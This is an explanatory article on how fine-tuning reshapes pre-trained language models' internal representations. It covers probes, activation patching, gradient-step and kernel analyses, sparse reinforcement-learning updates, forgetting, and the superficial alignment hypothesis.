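# How fine-tuning changes the internal representations of pre-trained models, and why the changes are hard to explain

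## What fine-tuning is and what counts as a model's internal representation

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably act as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset or against a reward. This changes its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Post-training is all the fine-tuning between the base model and the released model. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

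*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, to mean continued training on a smaller dataset at a lower learning rate (the setting that scales how far each update moves the weights), often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pre-training average. The smaller dataset can still be large. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) counted 939,344 conversations in the data for the first fine-tuning stage of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights.

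### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two main components. The attention module moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, with normalisation steps left out, as

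$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the layer below, and $h'_\ell$ is that vector after attention has added its output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split the vector at any depth into the contributions of each earlier component, which makes it feasible to look for the component that fine-tuning altered.

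After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones. When a prompt gives a text and then asks about it, the model therefore encodes the text before it has seen the question, and has to work out the answer at later positions. A training stage can change how the model encodes the text, what it computes at the later positions, or both.

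An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. The model computes new activations for each input, using the same weights. A representation is the way activations encode a piece of information.

### Reading information from a direction

Looking for encoded information in single neurons, each of which is one coordinate of an activation, mostly fails. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of input at once. A common explanation is that models encode more properties than they have coordinates, so the properties have to share coordinates, though Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large models.

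Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a vector $\phi$ of the same length as the activation, and reading along it means taking the projection

$$\phi \cdot h = \phi_1 h_1 + \phi_2 h_2 + \dots + \phi_d h_d$$

If $\phi$ represents positive sentiment, for example, a large value means that the activation strongly encodes positive sentiment. A direction that represents an interpretable property is called a feature. Barez and colleagues also require that pushing the activation along the direction changes the related behaviour.

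How far this picture holds has to be tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many properties that researchers have read off single directions, such as sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places, and some that resist this, such as the days of the week, which certain models arrange in a circle. It also describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to tell black discs from white ones in its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The activations had contained the information all along, but the first labels did not match how the model encoded it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a particular model,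 location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. Fine-tuning changes the model, so researchers need to check whether a direction found in the base model still represents the same feature afterwards.

### The training objectives

Pre-training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is large when the model gives the actual next token $x_t$ a low probability. The main kinds of fine-tuning differ in what objective they use in place of this one, or in what data they apply it to. Below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer.

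Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pre-training loss but applies it to example answers, usually in dialogues, so that the model learns to imitate them:

$$\text{minimise } -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. In its most common direct form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the objective is

$$\text{maximise } \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

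where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood when this stage began. Training widens the gap between the two answers, measured relative to that reference.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and receives a reward $r$ for each, from a second model that predicts human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum came out right. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

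$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which is zero when the two are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

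Developers run these stages in different orders. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which weights are trained, and it works with any of the objectives above. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two smaller matrices, a tall, thin $B$ and a short, wide $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in the original.

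All of these objectives are functions of output probabilities, and none has a term for activations. Even the KL penalty constrains only the distribution of answers to the training prompts. Many different internal representations can score equally well, so nobody can tell from the objective alone what fine-tuning changed inside the model.

### Weights, activations, computation, behaviour

The claim that fine-tuning changed a model can refer to its weights, activations, computation or behaviour. The weights practically always change. The activations change if the same input produces different vectors at some layer. The computation changes if the model uses a different procedure to get from input to output, and the behaviour changes if the model produces different outputs.

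A model's outputs can be correct without revealing how the model computed them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). People might do such sums with ordinary carrying, but the network had learned to get the right answers with a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

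Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while leaving a representation fixed. Suppose a toy model has an activation $h$ made of two numbers, and the first tracks whether a statement in the prompt is true, so that $h = (2, 1)$ for a true statement and $h = (-2, 1)$ for a false one. The rest of the model is a single readout vector $w$, and the model answers "True" when $w \cdot h$ is positive. With $w = (1, 0)$, the two scores are 2 and −2, so the model answers correctly both times. If fine-tuning changes only the readout, to $w = (0, 1)$, both scores become 1 and the model answers "True" to everything. The activations have not changed, and their first number still distinguishes true statements from false ones.

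Fine-tuning can also change the activations without changing the answers. For example, it could move the information about truth into the second coordinate, so that the activations become $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, and change the readout to $(0, 1)$ to match. The scores remain 2 and −2, so the answers stay the same. But someone who still reads along the old direction $(1, 0)$ now gets 1 in both cases and might conclude that the model no longer distinguishes true from false.

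Something close to the first case occurs in real models. Laubrock asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A linear classifier could recover the truth from the activations almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not track it, and post-training corrected them. The match with the toy example is not exact, because when Laubrock traced the correction in four models, the encoding of the statement itself in the lower half of the network contributed in all of them, strongly in one.

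Representations can also change while one measure of behaviour stays nearly constant. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact. The representations drifted only after orders of magnitude more training, when output of the deleted rules had long been near zero. Another measure of behaviour did change during this drift, as the models became worse at predicting permitted continuations of sequences that contained deleted rules.

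A claim that fine-tuning did not change a model's representation needs to specify a layer and a position, because if two models give different outputs for the same input, their computations must differ somewhere. A claim that it did not change the model's behaviour likewise needs to specify a set of inputs and a measure.

### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple linear classifier or regressor that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations, in effect by searching for a useful direction. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, in Laubrock's other experiment, probes could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but so could classifiers that used only word frequencies. On short chat messages, a probe on the raw token vectors, before any layer had processed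 them, did about as well as probes on layers deep in the network.

Pruning means deleting chosen weights or neurons, usually by setting them to zero, and observing what the model does without them. If removing a few neurons brings back an old ability, those neurons were probably suppressing it.

Activation patching tests how activations causally affect a model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from another run, and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the activation at one layer and position with the activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information that distinguishes the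 two landmarks. To study fine-tuning, researchers can save activations from the base model and insert them into the fine-tuned model as it runs on the same prompt.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out a task. It might include a few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module), some MLPs, and the paths that carry information between them. Researchers often use patching to find circuits.

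### The question

In 2023, Jain and colleagues asked, "does fine-tuning yield entirely novel capabilities or does it just modulate existing ones?" In their usage, a model has a capability if, for every input in a specified range, a linear readout at one of its layers gives the correct result. The range is needed because an 8-bit adder, for example, can add, but only numbers of up to 8 bits. They call the definition idealised, and it is also generous, since under it a model can have a capability that never appears in its outputs. But a definition of this kind is unavoidable here, because if capability meant only output, a model that stopped doing something would by definition have lost the ability, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

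Jain and colleagues describe three possible outcomes when developers use fine-tuning to remove a capability. Fine-tuning might add a minimal transformation on top of the capability, such as negating its result; it might delete the capability altogether; or it might amplify the use of another capability in its place. All three could produce the same refusals on a test set, but they would differ in how easily the old behaviour could return.

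Jain and colleagues found that there had been "minimal work" explaining how fine-tuning alters what a model learned in pre-training. Their experiments on small models with known capabilities suggested that fine-tuning adds a thin transformation, which they called a wrapper. The literature has grown since then, but researchers still describe the gap in similar words. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, write that how fine-tuning reshapes internal mechanisms "remains poorly understood", and Luo and colleagues see only "limited understanding" of what it does to representations from pre-training. Li and colleagues are referring to how changes in representation relate to the components that drive performance on a task, while Luo and colleagues are asking whether a model that stops showing a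 behaviour has also lost the representations behind it.

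## Theory: how a small training update moves weights and activations

The training objectives contain no term for activations, but every weight update moves them. If the update is small, calculus gives the size and direction of the movement, even on inputs outside the fine-tuning data.

### One gradient step

To calculate how one training step on example A changes an activation on a different example, B, let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations on the two examples at one layer and token position, $\theta$ the weights, and $\mathcal{L}_A$ the loss on A. The calculation needs two derivatives. The Jacobian $J_A = \partial h_A/\partial\theta$ has a row for each coordinate of the activation and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that coordinate changes with that weight. The gradient $g_A = \partial \mathcal{L}_A/\partial h_A$ points in the direction in which moving the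 activation would raise the loss fastest.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $J_A^\top g_A$. Gradient descent subtracts this, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J_A^\top g_A$$

A small change in the weights moves the activation on B by about $J_B\,\Delta\theta$, with an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Substituting gives

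$$\Delta h_B \approx -\eta\, J_B J_A^\top g_A$$

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses this formula, with B equal to A, to track activations during refusal training. In a transformer, the loss depends on activations at many positions, so the full change is a sum of such terms, one per position.

The matrix $J_B J_A^\top$ determines which other inputs the step affects. For a single weight matrix inside the network, it splits into two parts:

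$$J_B J_A^\top = (a_A \cdot a_B)\; D_B D_A^\top$$

Here $a$ is the vector that enters the weight matrix, and $D$ is the sensitivity of $h$ to the vector that comes out. If the input vectors for A and B are perpendicular, their dot product is zero, so the step on A has no effect on B through this matrix, however similar the two texts look to a person. A change therefore spreads to inputs that the model already processes similarly, and at the start of fine-tuning, pre-training has determined which inputs those are.

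As a two-dimensional example, let $h = Wx$, with $W$ starting as the identity matrix, so that activations initially equal inputs. Suppose the input is $x_A = (1, 0)$ and the loss gradient is $g_A = (0, -2)$, so the loss falls as the second coordinate of $h$ rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.2 to the lower-left entry of $W$ and changes nothing else.

| Input | Dot product with A | Activation before | Activation after |
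|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) |
| B: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.76) |
| C: (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D: (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.2) |

Training on A alone moves B 80% as far as A, leaves C where it was, and moves D the opposite way. The formula is exact here because the model is linear. In a deep network, the Jacobians depend on the weights, so the formula holds only for small steps.

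### From activations to output probabilities

The same derivation works for outputs. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, worked it out for classifiers, and Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended it to language models. The change in the log-probabilities on B after a step on A is a product of three factors:

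$$\Delta \log p_B \approx -\eta\; N_B\, K_{BA}\, G_A$$

$G_A$ is the gap between the model's prediction on A and the training target. With the usual loss it equals $p_A - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere. If the model already gives the target a probability of 0.99, the gap is close to zero and the step has little effect. $K_{BA}$ is the same product $J_B J_A^\top$, but for the scores that the model turns into probabilities. $N_B = I - \mathbf{1}p_B^\top$ subtracts a weighted average, which keeps the probabilities on B summing to one.

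Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, illustrates the similarity factor with handwritten digits. One deliberately large training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for a similar-looking image of a 9, but hardly affected an image of a 0. Over a full training run, the strength of these influences changed a lot, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. In an experiment on synthetic data, Ren tracked the model's prediction for an example with a wrong label. Similar examples with correct labels first pulled the prediction towards the correct class. It turned towards the wrong label only once the model had learned those examples and their gaps had shrunk.

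Ren and Sutherland use the decomposition to hypothesize why some hallucinations in language models grow stronger after fine-tuning. They suggest that training on an answer to question B also makes the model more likely to use phrases and facts from that answer when replying to question A.

The decomposition also explains why running DPO for too long in preference training makes even the preferred answers less likely. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes the third one down. Reversing the sign of the gap and taking a step of size 1 on the scores lowers the third score by 0.99 and raises the others by 0.90 and 0.09. The new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The first answer, already the most likely, has gained all the probability the third lost and about half of the second's, although training did not penalise the second.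 If the second answer is the preferred one, its probability falls unless the upward push on it outweighs this loss. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that take images as well as text, and traces it to rejected answers that were already very unlikely under the model.

### Does one step describe a whole fine-tuning run?

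Fine-tuning takes many steps, and each one alters the Jacobians that the next one depends on. The analysis would be far simpler if they barely changed. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether that is so. They measured similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the gradients of an output score $f$ at the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$:

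$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

If this kernel stays fixed, the effect of the whole run on a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples, with each example counting in proportion to its similarity to the new input. The path through weight space then doesn't matter. This description holds only if a linear approximation predicts how the outputs change and the gradients stay roughly as they were before fine-tuning.

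Malladi and colleagues prove that both conditions hold for a very wide network if fine-tuning poses the task in a form close to pre-training, so that the model can nearly do it already. In sentiment classification, for example, one can append "It was" to a film review and have the model choose between "great" and "terrible". A new, separately trained output layer does not satisfy this assumption.

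They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. With 16 examples per class, the fixed kernel reached 88.3% accuracy on one sentiment task, against 89.0% for real fine-tuning. On a task of sorting questions by type, it reached only 56.0% against 80.3%. The kernel came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and on 8 of these fine-tuning also consistently met both conditions. The thresholds were set by hand and were generous, with the linear approximation passing if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

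The failures partly support the theory. The prompt for the question-sorting task was only a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. But the kernel also did poorly on two inference tasks where the pre-trained model was already well above chance, and did well on two others where the model started near chance. Malladi and colleagues do not explain this.

The standard objection to the kernel view is that it rules out by assumption the changes in representation we most want to understand. A network with a fixed kernel can reweight the similarities it inherited from pre-training, but it cannot learn that two inputs it used to treat as unrelated belong together. Ren, Guo and Sutherland note that the kernel stays almost constant only in very wide networks with very small learning rates, and can otherwise change as the network's notion of similarity changes. In one of the 14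 tasks, the fixed kernel could sort news articles by topic, but the learning rate that gave the best fine-tuned model was too large for the kernel description to hold.

If the kernel view held for all fine-tuning, fine-tuning would not create capabilities, because it could only recombine existing gradient features. But the evidence covers only one small model on classification tasks, with at most 512 examples per class, and does not extend to a stage as large as OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning.

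### How many dimensions the update needs

A second line of older work asked how much freedom fine-tuning needs. Instead of training all $D$ weights, one can choose a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and only $d$ columns, and train a short vector $z$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ at which this restricted training reaches most of the performance of full fine-tuning, by convention 90%. Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2020. Malladi and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that fine-tuning in a small subspace can perform about as well as training every weight. A low intrinsic dimension means that good solutions are plentiful near the pre-trained weights, since even a random low-dimensional subspace through that point contains one. Unrestricted fine-tuning may still move the weights outside such a subspace.

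LoRA applies the same observation, and the kernel view offers a reason why it works. At the start of LoRA training, one of the two small matrices is random and the other is zero, so LoRA's gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections approximately preserve dot products if they keep enough dimensions. The kernel consists of dot products between gradients, so LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning and should learn nearly the same function. Malladi and colleagues stress that this explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour.

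Larger models seem to need less change. When Li and colleagues compared attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, the average KL divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B. They consider this broadly consistent with Aghajanyan and colleagues' work, reasoning that a larger model starts with more reusable features. The two models also come from different generations, so size may not fully explain the difference.

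### Feature distortion

A small update can still do damage if it moves some inputs and leaves related ones behind. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied this in a two-layer linear model, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ comes from pre-training and extracts features, and the head $v$, which is new, turns them into a prediction. For a squared loss, the gradient with respect to $B$ on one example is

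$$\nabla_B \mathcal{L} = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, v\, x^\top$$

Because of the factor $x^\top$, training changes the features only along directions that the training inputs span. Inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs, such as input C in the table above, keep their original features. The head, however, applies to every input.

Suppose $B = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the correct function is $1.2x_1 + 1.6x_2$, which is exactly twice the pre-trained feature. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with target 1.2. Training the head alone gives $v = 2$, and the model is right everywhere. Training both layers from $v = 0$ with very small steps raises the head to about 1.02 and the first entry of $B$ from 0.6 to about 1.18. Their product is 1.2, so the model is correct on the training example. But the second entry of $B$ is still 0.8, so the two entries no longer have the correct ratio they had before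 fine-tuning, and on the input $(0, 1)$ the model gives 0.81 instead of 1.6.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this and tested it on image classifiers with ten shifts between training and test data, such as sketches in one and photographs in the other. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on data like the training set, compared with 82.9% for training the head alone, but it did worse on the shifted data, with 59.3% compared with 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network gave 85.7% on data like the training set and 68.9% on the shifted data. This fits the theory, which predicts that the features change little when the head starts out nearly right.

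Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. In one dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but those of shifted images still moved nearly 90% as far, whereas in the linear model features perpendicular to the training data do not move at all. Language-model developers also usually keep the pre-trained output layer, so their starting point resembles the more favourable case. Ren's thesis analyses the same two-stage procedure and derives how the drift of hidden features depends on how long the head is trained first.

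### Which weights change in current models

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning (in which the paper includes DPO) left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning that started directly from a base model.

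The changed weights are spread over nearly all layers and matrices, and the average update matrix had over 99% of the highest possible rank. Sparsity and rank are separate properties. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that is zero except along its diagonal has only 0.02% of its entries filled, yet has full rank. A LoRA update can change every entry of a matrix that size but have a rank of only 16, say. The two methods can therefore change the weights in very different ways, even where they perform about equally well.

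Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with the unchanged weights frozen to check whether those weights mattered. The resulting models matched the originals to within 0.0001 in every weight and scored at least as well on every test. Two runs with different random seeds had about 60% of their changed weights in common, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was likely to produce, and found that an explicit KL penalty made little difference. The gap factor may explain why such text matters, because a target to which the model already assigns high probability produces a small gradient. This explanation fits less easily with one of their models, which was trained from a base version of Mistral with neither its own samples nor a KL penalty and still kept 76.9% of its weights unchanged.

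*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that the sparsity comes partly from rounding. These models store weights in a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change of 0.00005. On this account, reinforcement learning makes many tiny changes, and rounding hides those made to larger weights. The frozen-weight experiment suggests that the hidden changes contribute little to the result.

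*The Path Not Taken* also examines where updates fall relative to the structure of the pre-trained matrix. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each piece and together form the spectrum. The directions with the largest singular values are called principal. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards avoided the principal directions and preserved the spectrum, while supervised fine-tuning changed both. Disrupting the pre-trained structure made this pattern disappear, which is good evidence that the base model steers the updates. A variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions gave no gain over ordinary LoRA in this kind of reinforcement learning, and it often collapsed at higher learning rates.

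*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) examines the singular values of the update $\Delta W$ itself. One singular value stands out, and the rest drop rapidly before declining almost linearly in a long tail. Most of the improvement in reasoning comes from the component with the largest singular value, although that component does not make up most of the update by size. This may reconcile the high ranks with the older work on intrinsic dimension, because an update can spread over thousands of dimensions while the part that matters for a task occupies very few of them.

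### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning also tends to preserve old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning that reaches the same performance on the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in language and robotics models that the amount of forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting across their experiments ($R^2 = 0.96$).

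The difference arises from where the training answers come from. Suppose a base model answers a question wrongly half the time, gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, and gives another correct answer with probability 0.1. A fine-tuned model that is always right while staying as close as possible to the base model gives the two correct answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, at a KL divergence of 0.69 from the base model. If a supervised dataset contains only the rarer correct answer, the model learns to give it every time. This model is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and reinforces the successful ones, which favours the solution closer to the base model. Supervised training fits the model to the answers in its dataset, which may be arbitrarily far from what the base model would produce.

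Shenfeld and colleagues measure distance between output distributions, so their result does not identify which internal representations survived. It also does not imply that supervised fine-tuning must cause more forgetting. Training on answers close to what the model would have written should cause less forgetting. Similarly, Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on the model's own successful answers also produced sparse updates.

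### Distance and meaning

The first-order formula predicts the vector by which an activation will move, and the spectral studies show how an update is distributed across the weights, but neither explains what the directions mean. The reasoning result suggests that the size of a change is a poor guide to its meaning, since a small part of the update accounted for most of the gain. Li and colleagues similarly found that the layers with the largest changes are mostly not those with the most components that drive task performance.

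Labunets found that, in an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, training steps on the first word of a refusal changed the activations in a direction partly aligned with one that controls refusal. But the formula for the activation change gives only a vector of 2,048 numbers. To identify that vector as related to refusal, Labunets compared it with a direction obtained separately, from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

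## How much fine-tuning adds to what pre-training learned

Researchers have also estimated what fine-tuning adds without looking at weights or activations, by measuring how few examples or how short a prompt a base model needs to match the fine-tuned model's performance.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant.

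To test this, they took LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion weights, and fine-tuned it using only the supervised loss on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. None of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue, yet LIMA could hold a coherent conversation over several turns. Adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this, though so few examples could hardly have taught the skill from nothing.

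The comparison favors the hypothesis, though, because people choosing between two travel plans or two pieces of advice probably respond a good deal to format and tone, which fine-tuning should teach according to the hypothesis. Their choices are weak evidence about skills such as mathematics. The safety results were less impressive. The training set included 13 harmful or toxic prompts with full or partial refusals, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

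Two other observations point to the same conclusion as LIMA. LoRA often works about as well as full fine-tuning, which fits the low intrinsic dimension of many tasks. For some tasks, a prompt can replace fine-tuning altogether. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites URIAL, a method in which Lin and colleagues (2024) used a carefully designed prompt to get a base model to follow instructions. Prompting is the most direct evidence of the three because it leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged.

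Critics have read the hypothesis as a prediction that performance levels off after a few examples. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that on many tasks it levels off only after a substantial amount of post-training, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that nobody had defined "superficial". They proposed that the term cover whatever a model can do after only its output layer is retrained, and found that retraining that layer alone was not enough for school mathematics problems.

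LIMA's results and the critics' results are compatible. A model might need a few hundred examples to reach 70% on a task and a few million to reach 90%. Whether pre-training had already taught the task then depends on which score counts as being able to do it.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues deal with this by making the target score part of the definition. The complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

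$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would need some way to interpret English, plan the steps and calculate. A program that can use the weights $\theta$ of a language model might only have to load the model and add a prompt. The length of the shortest such program is the conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, and the difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pre-trained model.

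The length of a program is the size in bits of a Python script plus any data or weights it loads. Software libraries count as part of the machine and cost nothing, and so does the effort of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three kinds of program, matching the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis:

- Some add a compressed prompt to each question.
- Some contain compressed training examples, on which the program fine-tunes the model before answering.
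- Some contain ready-made LoRA weights, usually at 16 bits each.

The compression uses the model's predictions. A token that the model predicts with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to the compressed length, as it should if that length is meant to measure what the model did not know.

They tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which have 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. They mostly used versions from the end of the first stage of pre-training. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and following instructions that a program can check, such as "use only lowercase".

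Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, and one of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, medium-length ones contained training examples, and the longest contained LoRA weights. Part of the gain from such short programs may come from showing the model what form the answer should take, as Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis would predict.

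These results weaken Chen and colleagues' objection. Retraining only the output layer of Olmo3 7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, so the method's failure on mathematics does not show that mathematics needs a lot of new information. Program length also helps explain why the size of a weight update can be a misleading measure of how much information it adds. Other researchers have compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. But the largest dataset in these experiments takes only about 30 million bits, and anyone with the base model, the data and the training script can rebuild the update. An update can therefore change every weight and have full rank while adding little information.

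### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models with random weights, pre-trained models and post-trained models. For Olmo3 7B, their best mathematics score by any method was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from the pre-trained model. Reaching the pre-trained model's best score took a program of about 5 million bits in mathematics and 25 million in instruction following. With the post-trained model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. On this evidence, pre-training makes good performance possible, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

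Two details complicate this reading. The post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for both tasks, so post-training had already given the models much of what a program would otherwise have to supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which looks more like the critics' view that performance keeps rising.

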